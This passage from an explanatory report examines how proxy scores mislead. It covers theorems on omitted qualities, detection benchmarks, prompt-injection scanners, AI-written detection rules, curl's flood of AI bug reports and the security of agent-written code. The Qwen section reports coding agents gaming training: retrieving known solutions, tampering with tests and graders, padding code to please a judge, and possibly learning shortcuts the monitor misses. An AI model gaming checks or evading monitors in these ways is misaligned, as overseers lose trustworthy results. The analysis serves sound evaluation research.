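More generally, they found that the case for rewarding one task weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure. They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A software company can do this by having one agent write code and another review the code's security. The fixed fee is harder to copy because a salaried employee still brings some willingness to do the job, while reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored behaviour more likely, changes a model only through the score. The nearest equivalent is probably to train the model less hard on that score.

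### What happens to the qualities a score omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a related result that involves no wages. It rests on these conditions:

1. The user values several attributes, and more of any one is always better.
2. The attributes compete for limited resources, so lowering any one of them leaves room to raise another.
3. Each attribute has a minimum.
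4. The proxy counts only some of the attributes and rises with each one it counts.
5. The system keeps improving the proxy as far as it can and settles in a final state.

In that final state, every attribute the measure omits is at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower one slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the measure includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

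Suppose a team has 10 hours to split between raising detection (d hours) and cutting false alarms (q hours). The value of the result is √d + √q, so each extra hour on one task adds less than the hour before. If the score counts only detection, the team scores highest by spending all 10 hours on it.

| Hours on detection | Hours on false alarms | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
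| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The highest score therefore gives 29% less value than an even split. The theorem implies the zero in the last row but not the 29%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", since a user might care very little about what the score left out.

Their second theorem gives the conditions for the loss to have no limit. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the feasible states above any given value must form a closed and bounded set, which means roughly that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. In the example, nobody can spend fewer than zero hours on false alarms, so maximising detection never brings the value below 3.16.

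The size of the loss also depends on how the qualities combine. If the value is the sum of the square roots, a detector with a terrible false alarm rate is still worth something. If the value were √(d × q), an even split would give 5 and putting all the effort into detection would give 0, as with the contractor. The invented company's choice was closer to this second case, because rule A's false alarms outweighed its better detection rate.

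### When the harm does not occur

A team that starts with 2 hours on detection and moves towards 10 gains value until it reaches the even split. Value then falls, but the team is worse off than at the start only after it passes 8 hours. Almost two-thirds of the drop from the peak comes in the tenth hour, so stopping slightly short of 10 avoids most of the harm. It is hard to tell when to stop, though, because the score rises the whole way.

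Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in an invented example of a website that recommends content. Total value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the score counts only revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. It also eventually fell with every other pair of qualities they put in the score.

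Optimising for one quality also does no harm when the same work improves the omitted quality enough. Suppose each hour spent on detection also reduces false alarms as much as six minutes of direct work on them would. Spending all 10 hours on detection then gives a value about 9% below the best possible, instead of 29%. If the side benefit of each hour is worth 30 minutes, spending all the time on detection is the best choice. The theorem does not cover this case, because giving up the reduction in false alarms would not allow any more detection. Giving OpenAI's code reviewer more context and tools improved detection and reduced false alarms in this way.

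When the qualities do compete, one remedy is to forbid any change in the omitted ones, so that every gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. GitHub's limit on lost recall did roughly this for one known quality, but doing it for a long list of unknown ones is much harder. Limits also cannot remove a conflict between goals. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that improved a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of clusters. It raised the coherence score by creating more and smaller clusters, until the deeper levels broke up into single items and the hierarchy was unusable. The engineers limited the number of levels and added another measure of usability. In 15 runs, the agent never met all three usability criteria at once, which the paper attributes to a conflict between them rather than to poor tuning.

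The other remedy is to revise the score regularly so that it counts whatever matters most at the time. In the 10-hour example, a manager would reward detection until the team reached 5 hours and then stop or change the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that such revisions guarantee improvement if the system wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough for a person to react.

### The Qwen team's experiments

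The Qwen team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, argues from experience at the Chinese company Alibaba that checks on coding agents need this kind of revision. The paper, published in June 2026, sets three demands on any signal used to train an agent:

- **Scalability:** it must be cheap enough to produce in the quantities that training needs.
- **Faithfulness:** it must reflect what the user wants, including the parts that are hard to specify.
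- **Robustness:** it must stay accurate on varied and hostile inputs, and while a model trains against it.

The team says most existing checks meet only two of these criteria. Tests are cheap to run and fairly robust but cover little of what users want. Language models acting as judges are also cheap to run and more faithful, but a stronger model can exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too slow. The team tried four sources of reward, each for a different kind of work.

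| Work | Source of the reward | One of the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in existing projects | Tests, plus a monitor of the agent's actions | Passes without flagged behaviour rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
| Building web pages | A judge model that sees the page in use | Score in human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
| Everyday programming | Engineers' replies to an assistant | Score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 54.2% to 59.8% |
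| Building whole programs | An agent that inspects and tests the code | Score of 23.5, against 21.6 with the same amount of unfiltered data |

The team used the monitor because better tests could not stop the agent from retrieving existing solutions. They had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it, but the agent still retrieved the solution in about 4% of training runs. Of those runs, 72% passed, compared with 60% overall. The monitor checks the record of each run, including commands, files opened and network access, and lowers the reward for suspicious patterns. As training continues, a reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts and adds them to the monitor's list.

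Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the share of runs that passed with flagged behaviour fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The total pass rate also fell, from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a comparison based only on test results would have favoured the model that cheated more often.

The improvement in "clean" passes is less certain, because the monitor used in training also determined which passes were clean. The agent may have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect. The published averages imply that about 65% of unflagged runs passed before the change and 61% after it. The monitor therefore seems to have made the agent cheat less without making it noticeably better at solving tasks honestly. However, the tasks on which it used to cheat may have been harder.

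The web-page experiment is a clear case of a score failing under training. When a judge model read the source code and looked at still images, the agent learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had described this risk with a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be longer, so selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. The Qwen team switched to a judge that sees recordings of a browser clicking and typing through the page. Code length then stayed stable, and scores on test tasks were higher than with the older judges.

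For everyday programming, the team used 125,528 sessions between the company's engineers and an assistant. A language model classified each reply. After the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The best method trained the model towards work that engineers approved and away from work they rejected. It raised the score on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. The team calls users the most faithful judges, but it measured the benefit on benchmarks, so the results don't show whether users were more satisfied.

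When grading whole programs, the evaluating agent sometimes repaired the code first or excused test failures. Revised instructions raised the rate at which it picked the best of up to four programs from 57.9% to 67.4%, but an even more detailed version lowered it to 59.6%. Training on 9,139 examples that an evaluator had approved worked better than training on the same number of random examples. Training on all 19,050 available examples without an evaluator worked better still, with a score of 24.8, but took more computing.

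The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, and that the checks must develop along with it. The longer web code and the retrieved solutions fit this claim. But the monitoring experiment compared a regularly updated monitor with none at all, so it can't show how much the updating contributed. Measuring that would require a run with a fixed list of patterns. The team leaves for future work a full training loop in which the evaluator and the coding agent improve together.

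### What would have to be measured

Critics of the fourth view can accept all the mathematics and still reply that it proves a risk under certain assumptions without showing how large the loss is in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper about much larger dangers, distinguishes between a score whose error is small on the examples someone has tested and one whose error is small for every system that optimisation could produce. Only the second limits the harm. If the score never differs from the true value by more than e, the highest-scoring system is at most 2e worse than the best one, because the score can overrate the highest-scoring system by up to e and underrate the best one by up to e. A good benchmark result gives no such guarantee, since training may produce behaviour unlike anything in the benchmark.

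To find the actual loss for a coding agent, researchers would have to measure both the score and the qualities it omits at several stages of training. That would show whether false alarms, security holes or maintainers' objections increase, stay level or decrease as the score rises. They would also need the operator's costs, to find where the total value peaks and how far past that point developers usually go. Finally, they would need a check that, unlike the Qwen team's monitor, had played no part in the training.

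*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a similar design in 2022, comparing the score used for optimisation with a separate "gold" score representing true quality. It warned that its findings might not hold once models could actively manipulate the score, which the models it studied were too weak to do. In the Qwen team's training runs, agents tampered with tests 3.7% of the time and with the grading system 8.3% of the time, so it is doubtful that the 2022 curves apply to current agents. Experiments that grade agents on hidden tests directly measure part of the loss of quality, but only for qualities that someone has written tests for.

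## Do headline detection scores pick the detector an operator would choose?

An operator choosing between detectors usually has a published score for each and little time to try them all. The score is a good guide if the operator would still pick the top-scoring detector after seeing how many real cases each one finds and how many false alarms it raises. Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 include enough figures to check this.

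### The insider-threat benchmark

*OrgForge-IT* tests how well ten models detect employees who misuse their access. This is the benchmark in which two models had the same F1 but very different false positive rates. The models read 2,904 simulated records, including logins, emails and chat messages, from 51 days at an invented company. Only 106 of the records are signs of wrongdoing.

Each model first reads the records a week at a time and picks out people who deserve a closer look. It then gets the full history of each of those people and decides whether they are innocent. The leaderboard counts two culprits. DeepSeek v3.2 picked out 3 people and Llama 3.3 70B picked out 41, but both ended up accusing the two culprits and the same innocent man. That makes two true positives, one false positive and no misses, so both models have an F1 of

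2 × 2 / (2 × 2 + 1 + 0) = 0.80

This F1 covers only the final verdicts and leaves out the 38 innocent people whom Llama investigated and then cleared. The first-stage F1 does separate the two models, at 0.80 for DeepSeek and 0.09 for Llama. Working from records that predate any wrongdoing, DeepSeek flagged 1 of 48 innocent employees and Llama flagged 39, which gives the false positive rates of 2.1% and 81.3%.

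Jeffrey Flynt, who built the benchmark, calls Llama "operationally disqualified". Whether an operator would agree depends on who does the second stage. In the benchmark the model does it, so the extra investigations take only computing time. If security staff did it, they would have to go through 41 people's messages instead of 3.

Two models, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also cleared the innocent man whose account an attacker had taken over. They detected that the suspicious login came from a device unlike his own while he was working normally elsewhere. Both have an F1 of 1.0 and flagged only 1 of the 48 innocent employees, so an operator who picked from the top of the leaderboard would have done well.

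The evidence for that ranking is thin, because the verdict on one man accounts for the whole difference between 1.0 and 0.80. The false positive rates are uncertain too. One false alarm among 48 people is compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 11%. In a company of 10,000, that would mean flagging between about 5 and 1,100 innocent people.

The leaderboard also leaves out a third employee, who carelessly put a password in some code. The first stage flags only people with at least two suspicious signs, and this employee showed one. A separate scan looks for such passwords, but the main scores don't include its results. A company that worries more about carelessness than about theft would learn little from those scores.

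### How to score 95.6% by flagging everything

A detector can get a high F1 just because of the mix of cases in the test. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested open-source scanners meant to detect hostile prompts sent to applications built on language models. Their test set had 11,000 hostile prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. They point out that a scanner could reach an F1 of 95.6% on this set even with a false positive rate of 100%.

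It would only have to flag every prompt. Out of every 12 prompts it would then have 11 true positives, one false positive and no misses, so

F1 = 2 × 11 / (2 × 11 + 1 + 0) = 22/23

A detector that flags every case has an F1 of 2b / (1 + b), where b is the share of cases that are real. This baseline is 67% when half the cases are real and 0.2% when one in 1,000 is, so an F1 score means little without comparing it to the baseline.

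Gakh and Bahsi replaced F1 with a weighted version that treats precision as 11 times as important as the detection rate. This changed the scanners' ranking, but a high score doesn't guarantee few false alarms. A scanner that flagged every prompt would score 91.7% on the weighted measure, and a scanner that wrongly flagged half of the harmless prompts scored 95.2%.

The table shows two of the products, LLM Guard and Vigil, at two settings each. The last column gives F1 recalculated from the published rates, assuming 1% of prompts are hostile.

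| Scanner and setting | Hostile prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 in the test | F1 if 1% are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard, whole prompt | 99.9% | 12.7% | 0.994 | 0.14 |
| LLM Guard, sentence by sentence | 100% | 15.7% | 0.993 | 0.11 |
| Vigil, threshold 0.98 | 98.6% | 5.0% | 0.991 | 0.28 |
| Vigil, threshold 0.999 | 96.8% | 1.4% | 0.983 | 0.58 |

The setting with the lowest F1 in the test has by far the highest F1 when hostile prompts are rare. All four rows of the table use the same underlying classifier, but LLM Guard fixes the threshold at 0.92, while Vigil lets the user choose it. The table therefore mostly compares operating points, and someone who read it as a ranking of products would wrongly conclude that LLM Guard recognises attacks better.

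For 10,000 prompts, 100 of them hostile, the two published rates imply that LLM Guard in whole-prompt mode would flag about 3 more hostile prompts than Vigil at its strictest setting, and about 1,120 more harmless ones. An operator who preferred LLM Guard would have to think that stopping one more attack was worth about 360 false alarms. That might be true for a system that can move money, but probably not for one that answers questions about opening hours.

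### Counting requests or counting alerts

Both rates also depend on what counts as a case. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, studied scanners that send test requests to a website and look for signs of a vulnerability in the responses. Of the 200 requests they prepared for two practice websites, 87 exposed a vulnerability and 113 were harmless. Burp Suite, a commercial scanner, flagged 70 of the requests that exposed a vulnerability and 21 of the harmless ones.

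Burp Suite groups the requests it flags by page address, so these 91 requests became about 30 alerts. All 21 false positives were in about five alerts that also contained real vulnerabilities. The scanner's precision is 77% when counted by request, but 100% when counted by alert, if an alert is correct whenever it contains at least one real vulnerability. A developer will find something to fix in every alert, but in some of them will first have to separate the real vulnerabilities from the false positives.

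Grouping matters more when a second program filters the alerts. Sun and colleagues had language models judge whole alerts, so deleting a false positive also deleted every real vulnerability in the same alert. The models removed at most 9 of the 21 false positives, and the best results that removed 9 also lost 25 of the 70 real vulnerabilities, which lowered the detection rate from 80.5% to 51.7%.

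They then had a model judge each request separately, after sending the request again and reading the new response. In principle this can never be worse, since the model could always give every request in an alert the same verdict. In practice the gain was modest:

| Filter | False positives removed | Real vulnerabilities lost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 21 | 0 of 70 | 77% |
| Whole alerts | 9 | 25 | 79% |
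| Single requests | 10 | 22 | 81% |
| Single requests, more detailed instructions | 10 | 16 | 83% |

The improvement from the more detailed instructions could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

Most operators would probably leave this filter off, although it removes 48% of false positives. Even the best version removed more real vulnerabilities than false positives. All ten false positives it removed were reports of SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, but it also removed 13 of the 18 real reports of that type. It changed nothing for two of the other three vulnerability types.

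Sun and colleagues repeated the test with ZAP, a free scanner that groups its findings differently. Again, most of the false positives (26 of 27) were in groups that also contained real vulnerabilities. Judging requests one at a time removed 8 false positives but lost 7 of 55 real findings, which is a better trade-off than with Burp Suite but still a substantial loss. The problem therefore isn't limited to Burp Suite, though its severity depends on how a scanner groups its findings.

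### Detection rules written by an AI agent

Some security companies now use language models to write detection rules, as the invented company did with its coding agent. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, built an agent called ADÉ that studies one malicious email and writes a rule to catch others like it. A person reviews each rule before the company uses it.

Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, compared ADÉ's rules with rules written by Sublime's own experts. The researchers all work for Sublime, so the company was evaluating its own product, but their preprint includes the counts used to calculate the scores. They hid one expert rule at a time from ADÉ, gave it a single email that the hidden rule would have caught, and ran the hidden rule and ADÉ's new rule on about 45,000 emails from a two-week period. They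 measured detection accuracy, robustness and economic cost.

The accuracy score averages two shares of the emails a rule flags: the share that are malicious, and the share that are malicious and caught by no other rule. The second share is higher for rules that add to the existing collection, which matters to a team running hundreds of rules together. Neither share counts the threats a rule misses. Bertiger and colleagues left these out because nobody knows how many malicious emails there are in total. Calculating a detection rate requires that total, but comparing two rules on the same emails does not, since the rule that catches more malicious emails misses fewer.

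| Rule for detecting | Threats caught, expert | Threats caught, ADÉ | False alarms, expert | False alarms, ADÉ | Score, expert | Score, ADÉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake voicemail notices | 304 | 6 | 40 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Fake Coinbase messages | 33 | 116 | 2 | 16 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All 11 rules (total, or average score) | 3,345 | 740 | 66 | 16 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

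The experts and ADÉ each won five of the 11 comparisons on score and tied one. But the experts' rules caught more threats in ten of them, including all five that ADÉ won on score. ADÉ's rule caught more threats in only one comparison, which it lost on score. An operator who relied on the score would replace the expert's voicemail rule with one that misses at least 298 of the threats the expert's rule caught.

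In a company blog post, Filar and Bertiger (2025) say the agent's rules achieved near-perfect precision. Ten of the 11 rules raised no false alarms, but the other raised 16, so the agent's overall precision was 97.9%, compared with 98.1% for the experts' rules. The experts' 66 false alarms came to fewer than five a day, so in practice the two sets of rules differed mainly in the threats they missed.

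The comparison puts the agent at a disadvantage, because it saw one email while the experts wrote their rules from many. Bertiger and colleagues acknowledge this and that the agent's rules find less. A narrow rule can still be worth having if it covers a gap quickly. The emails had been submitted to Sublime for analysis, so they probably included a far higher proportion of malicious ones than an ordinary inbox, where precision would be lower for both sets of rules. The preprint lists 18 rules as tested but gives results for only 11.

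The other two measures are further from what an operator needs. A program scores robustness by reading the rule, without trying to get past it. It deducts points for exact matches on things an attacker can easily change, such as a web address, and adds points for describing behaviour. The agent and the experts scored almost the same, at about 69 out of 100. It isn't clear whether that is good, because the preprint labels these figures "brittleness", where a high number is bad, while the blog post treats a robustness score above 68 as a sign of a durable rule.

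The cost was between $1.51 and $5.13 per rule. This covers the attempts the agent needed to produce a rule with valid syntax, but not the reviewer's time.

Few outside evaluations of generated rules exist. *GRIDAI* (2025), a system that writes and repairs rules for detecting network intrusions, checks its rules in several stages because models introduce errors of syntax and meaning. *GRIDAI* describes this problem as rarely considered in the field. The broadest comparison of models comes from Microsoft. In *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave 16 model configurations 50 tasks. Each task required reading reports about an attack, exploring logs from a staged version of it and writing a rule to detect it.

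The finished rule accounts for 65% of the total score. The rest is for intermediate steps, such as finding the right report or running at least two successful queries. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in total and on the finished rules alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came eighth on the finished rules but third in total, because it did so well on the intermediate steps. Scores for those steps are useful for training an agent or finding out where it fails, but a security team deploys only the rule. The differences between the models in the middle are small, so their exact places are uncertain.

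Chakraborty and colleagues grade a finished rule by combining the F1 of the records it returns with another model's score for how the rule is written. They don't publish a separate false alarm rate, and the logs cover only one to three days of activity. They acknowledge that the benchmark cannot reproduce the volume of data in a real security centre. A team could use the benchmark to choose a model to try out, but not to predict how many alerts that model's rules would raise each day.

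### What vulnerability finders send to maintainers

Tests that include harmless cases at least reveal how often models that look for vulnerabilities directly raise false alarms. Sun and colleagues also had six language models judge their 200 requests without a scanner. The models found between 95% and 100% of the vulnerabilities but wrongly flagged between 50% and 85% of the harmless requests. Those false positive rates are higher than the 15% to 46% that *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* measured on single functions. Burp Suite had a lower detection rate than any of the six models, but it also had the lowest false positive rate, at 19%.

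But even a test with harmless cases can't show what happens when thousands of people run such tools and send the results to the same few volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, has described this in detail. Curl is a data transfer program with billions of installations, and anyone can report a suspected vulnerability in it.

At the start of 2026, curl was receiving many worthless AI-written reports. In January, seven arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). Some described genuine bugs, but none described a vulnerability, and the team took a good while to work that out. Curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities to give people less reason to send poor reports. Stenberg did not oppose the tools themselves, and said in a talk that they sometimes found flaws other tools had missed (Brockmeier,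 *Open source security in spite of AI*, February 2026).

By April, a few months later, worthless reports were no longer a problem, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, which matched or exceeded the rate in 2024, before AI-written reports became common. It was also receiving twice as many reports as in 2025. The Swedish magazine Elektroniktidningen reported a rise from one every 50 hours in 2025 to one a day by spring. According to the magazine's *Nödrop*, more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

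Another 30% of curl's reports described ordinary bugs, so the reports' precision is about 15% if only security problems count as successes and about 45% if any real bug counts. A bug-finding benchmark would count any real bug. But someone has to work out that an attacker couldn't exploit an ordinary bug, so for the security team the report is a false alarm, though a useful one. In his October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg called AI great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context.

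The workload kept growing even after precision recovered. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in May that reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024 and that he was working more than ever before. Assessing one report takes hours or days, and a good report takes longer than a bad one because nobody can dismiss it at a glance. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, writes that about ten new reports arrived each day during one week in October. Even at two hours each, assessing them would take 20 hours a day. Thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting at the time, and the team decided to handle all but the serious ones in public from then on.

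Many reports are also duplicates, because several people run the same tools on the same code. A test that grades one tool at a time would give each duplicate full credit as a correct detection, but it is almost no use to the maintainer. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that Willy Tarreau, who maintains HAProxy, told colleagues it had become pointless to keep such flaws secret until a fix is ready, since someone else could publish the same finding the next day. The article includes similar accounts from other maintainers.

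Curl's maintainers can't switch to a rule that raises fewer alerts, as the invented company could, because other people run the detectors. They also can't discard reports at random to save time. Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop* that the reports are usually accurate, though far too wordy, and that ignoring a real vulnerability would leave users exposed.

Senders could report fewer minor flaws and include more fixes. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Its own analysis rated 44 of them low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). All 45 came with a way to reproduce the problem, and many with a suggested patch. That should reduce the time needed to check each one, which neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate measures.

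### When a summary score is enough

Gakh and Bahsi defend F1 for one purpose. On a single dataset, they say, it is enough for comparing scanners with one another, and the trouble starts when someone applies the result to a different mix of cases. This is a reasonable defence, and the formula shows how far it goes. If a test has P real cases, then

F1 = 2TP / (P + TP + FP)

If a detector with an F1 score of F raises one more false alarm, it must find F / (2 − F) more real cases to keep the same score. That is two-thirds of a case at an F1 of 0.80, almost a whole case at 0.99, and only a ninth at 0.20. Under F1, a false alarm therefore counts as a fraction of a missed case, and that fraction rises with the score. An operator can safely follow the F1 ranking if their cases resemble the test set and they weigh false alarms against missed cases in about the same proportion.

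If one detector is at least as good as another on both detection rate and false positive rate, the relative harm of misses and false alarms doesn't affect the choice, and F1 can't rank the better detector lower, whatever the mix of cases. The top two models in *OrgForge-IT* missed nobody and made fewer false accusations than the others, so adding the false positive rate broke a tie lower in the ranking but didn't change the top. Claude Opus 4.6 also stayed first in Microsoft's benchmark when only the finished rules counted.

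F1 can also be a better headline score than detection rate. In the comparison on 200 web requests, ranking by detection rate would put Burp Suite last and the model with the most false alarms joint first. Burp Suite has the highest F1 calculated from the published counts, at 0.79 compared with at most 0.74 for the language models, and it also has the lowest false positive rate.

Rankings changed only where a detector was better on one rate and worse on the other, or where the score left out something the operator needed. Assuming that only 1% of prompts were hostile moved Vigil's strictest setting from last to first. Counting the threats each email rule caught put the experts clearly ahead of the agent, with whom they had been tied. Dropping the credit for intermediate steps moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 from third to eighth.

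A team that tests successive versions of its detector on a sample of its own traffic has a fixed base rate, and the consequences of errors stay fairly stable. It can therefore agree on one score for comparing releases instead of debating each one. Readers of a public leaderboard may include a bank, a school and a volunteer project like curl, whose base rates and consequences of errors differ widely. They need both error rates and the number of alerts per day to work out which detector suits them.

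## Does code that passes its tests meet the requirements the tests leave out?

Functional tests check that a feature does what someone asked for. The people who take over the code also need it to resist attackers, stay easy to change, and satisfy colleagues whose wishes were left out of the written request. Three benchmarks published between December 2025 and November 2026 each ran functional tests and also measured one of these needs. Their results show how far working code falls short and give some idea of whether better models alone will fix the problem.

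### Security

In "vibe coding", a user describes the software they want in plain language and accepts what an AI agent writes with little review. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the benchmark SusVibes to find out how often this leaves a security hole. It has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects, and each one goes back to a mistake that a human developer made and the project later corrected. The researchers built the tasks as follows:

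1. Take a change that fixed a known vulnerability and added tests for it.
2. Go back to the version just before the fix, in which the feature works but is vulnerable, and have an AI agent delete the feature.
3. Have a second agent write a request for the missing feature, describing what it should do without mentioning security.
4. Give the request to the agent under test. Run the older tests to see whether its code works, and the tests from the fix to see whether it avoids the vulnerability.

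They kept a task only if the vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the corrected code passed both. They also read every security test and rewrote any that depended on the details of one fix, because such tests had caused many false rejections in SWE-bench.

In one task, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet had to write the function that checks passwords in the web framework Django. Its function works, but it returns immediately when an account has no usable password. The secure version first runs a dummy check that takes about as long as a real one. Without that delay, an attacker can work out which usernames exist by timing the responses. A test that checks only what the function returns can't catch this.

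In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report published *Capability Without Security*, which tested four newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash) on SusVibes and an older benchmark of short code snippets. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) says the study used 200 tasks. It reports that 83% to 95% of the models' solutions worked, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the security flaw. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* page gives 24% to 36% as a share of the working code, which would make it about 20% to 34% of all solutions.

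Checkmarx, which sells security tools for software, initiated and paid for the study. It benefits from the finding that AI-written code needs a security review, although it states that Kabanov's organisation kept full control of the design and conclusions. The university researchers who built SusVibes had found the same pattern in older models:

| Model and agent program | Works | Works and avoids the flaw | Share of working code that avoids it |
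|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SWE-agent | 18.3% | 6.5% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SWE-agent | 37.1% | 12.9% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenHands | 19.9% | 8.1% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, OpenHands | 50.5% | 10.8% | 21% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Kabanov's four models | 83–95% | 24–36% | about 25–33% |

These percentages don't apply to AI-written code in general. Every SusVibes task is a feature that a person once built with a vulnerability, so the original human code would score 100% on function and 0% on security. The models beat that baseline, but many of the flaws were public before the models were trained. The benchmark therefore can't show whether models write less secure code than people do. Its security tests also cover only one known flaw per task, so code that passes them may contain others.

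### Is the security gap shrinking?

The last column of the table doesn't reliably show progress, because a weak model solves fewer tasks and may solve mainly those that are easy to make secure. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared their four models only on tasks that all of them had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided the flaw in an average of 30.4% of these tasks across three agent programs, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro in 21.4%. With SWE-agent alone, the newer model did better.

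Results improved somewhat from 2025 to 2026. Out of 100 requests, Claude 4 Sonnet produced 57 working features, 45 of them vulnerable. A model in the middle of Kabanov's ranges would produce about 89 working features, 59 of them vulnerable. The share of working features that are vulnerable falls from 79% to 66%, and the number of secure working features rises from 12 to 30. But a team that accepts everything that passes the functional tests would take on 14 more vulnerable features per 100 requests, because fewer attempts would fail those tests. The comparison is rough, since the two studies may have run the models differently.

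Veracode, a security company with a commercial interest in the result, reports that AI-generated code has not become more secure on average. For its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), it gave models 80 coding tasks without any security guidance. Veracode's *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026) puts the average security pass rate at 56% and says the failure rate has not moved. Most models were close to 50%, but GPT-5.5 reached 68%. The average can stay flat while the best models improve, and a company choosing a model cares mostly about the best ones.

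Prompting for security helps only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the number of secure, working solutions rose from 22 to 28 out of 186. When they instead had the agent choose the likely weaknesses from a list, it picked about seven per task, although most tasks had only one, and it often missed the right one. This approach produced 27 secure solutions, but the total number of working solutions fell from 106 to 93.

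Kabanov tried several measures on the newer models. Telling them to follow good security practice added between 1 and 8 percentage points. Asking them to reason harder did nothing for security and halved the number of working solutions. Two other steps helped a good deal more:

- Making the model write a threat model first, meaning a plan of how someone might attack the feature, raised the share of secure, working solutions to 43–49%.
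- Adding a separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%.

Claude 4 Sonnet had gained less than three points from choosing the likely weaknesses beforehand, which is similar to writing a threat model. The newer models gained at least seven. This is weak evidence because the instructions differed, but it suggests that better models benefit more from security planning, even if they rarely do it unprompted.

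With both steps, computing costs were four to five times those of writing the code alone. If a plain run cost $2, the extra steps would add $6 to $8 per request, or roughly $30 to $40 for each additional feature without the flaw. Most companies would pay that to avoid a vulnerability. On ordinary work, where fewer features are hazardous, each vulnerability avoided would cost more.

In several cases Kabanov audited, a model named the exact defence in its plan but still wrote the vulnerable version. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) also found agents that identified a risk and still produced insecure code. It recommends that an unresolved risk block the work, because an agent can otherwise leave a warning in a comment and continue. *SecureVibe* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the smaller Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes and found that the stronger model more often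 planned, wrote and tested suitable protections. Writing a protection correlated most strongly with passing the security tests (0.47), followed by planning one (0.29) and testing one (0.20).

### Code that has to grow

Most coding benchmarks grade a program once and then discard it, so messy code has no consequences for the agent. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) make agents build on their own earlier code. The benchmark has 36 problems, each split into three to eight checkpoints (196 in total). At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but not its earlier reasoning. It never sees the tests.

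In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches source code. The first version has to handle only Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that spread the rules for Python throughout its first version has to rewrite much of it, while one that kept them in a separate part can add languages more easily.

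The researchers measure two kinds of untidiness. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complex. To calculate it, they give each function a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, roughly one more than its number of decisions. Erosion is the share of all functions' total mass that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10.

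Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and ten functions of 16 lines each with a complexity of 4. Mass is complexity times the square root of the line count, so the large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160, and the small ones have a mass of 4 × 4 = 16 each, or 160 together. The large function has half the total mass, so erosion is 50%. A new feature needs 44 lines and four decisions. If the agent adds them to the large function, its mass grows to 20 × 12 = 240 and erosion rises to 60%. If the agent writes a new function instead, the feature works equally well, but erosion falls to about 45%.

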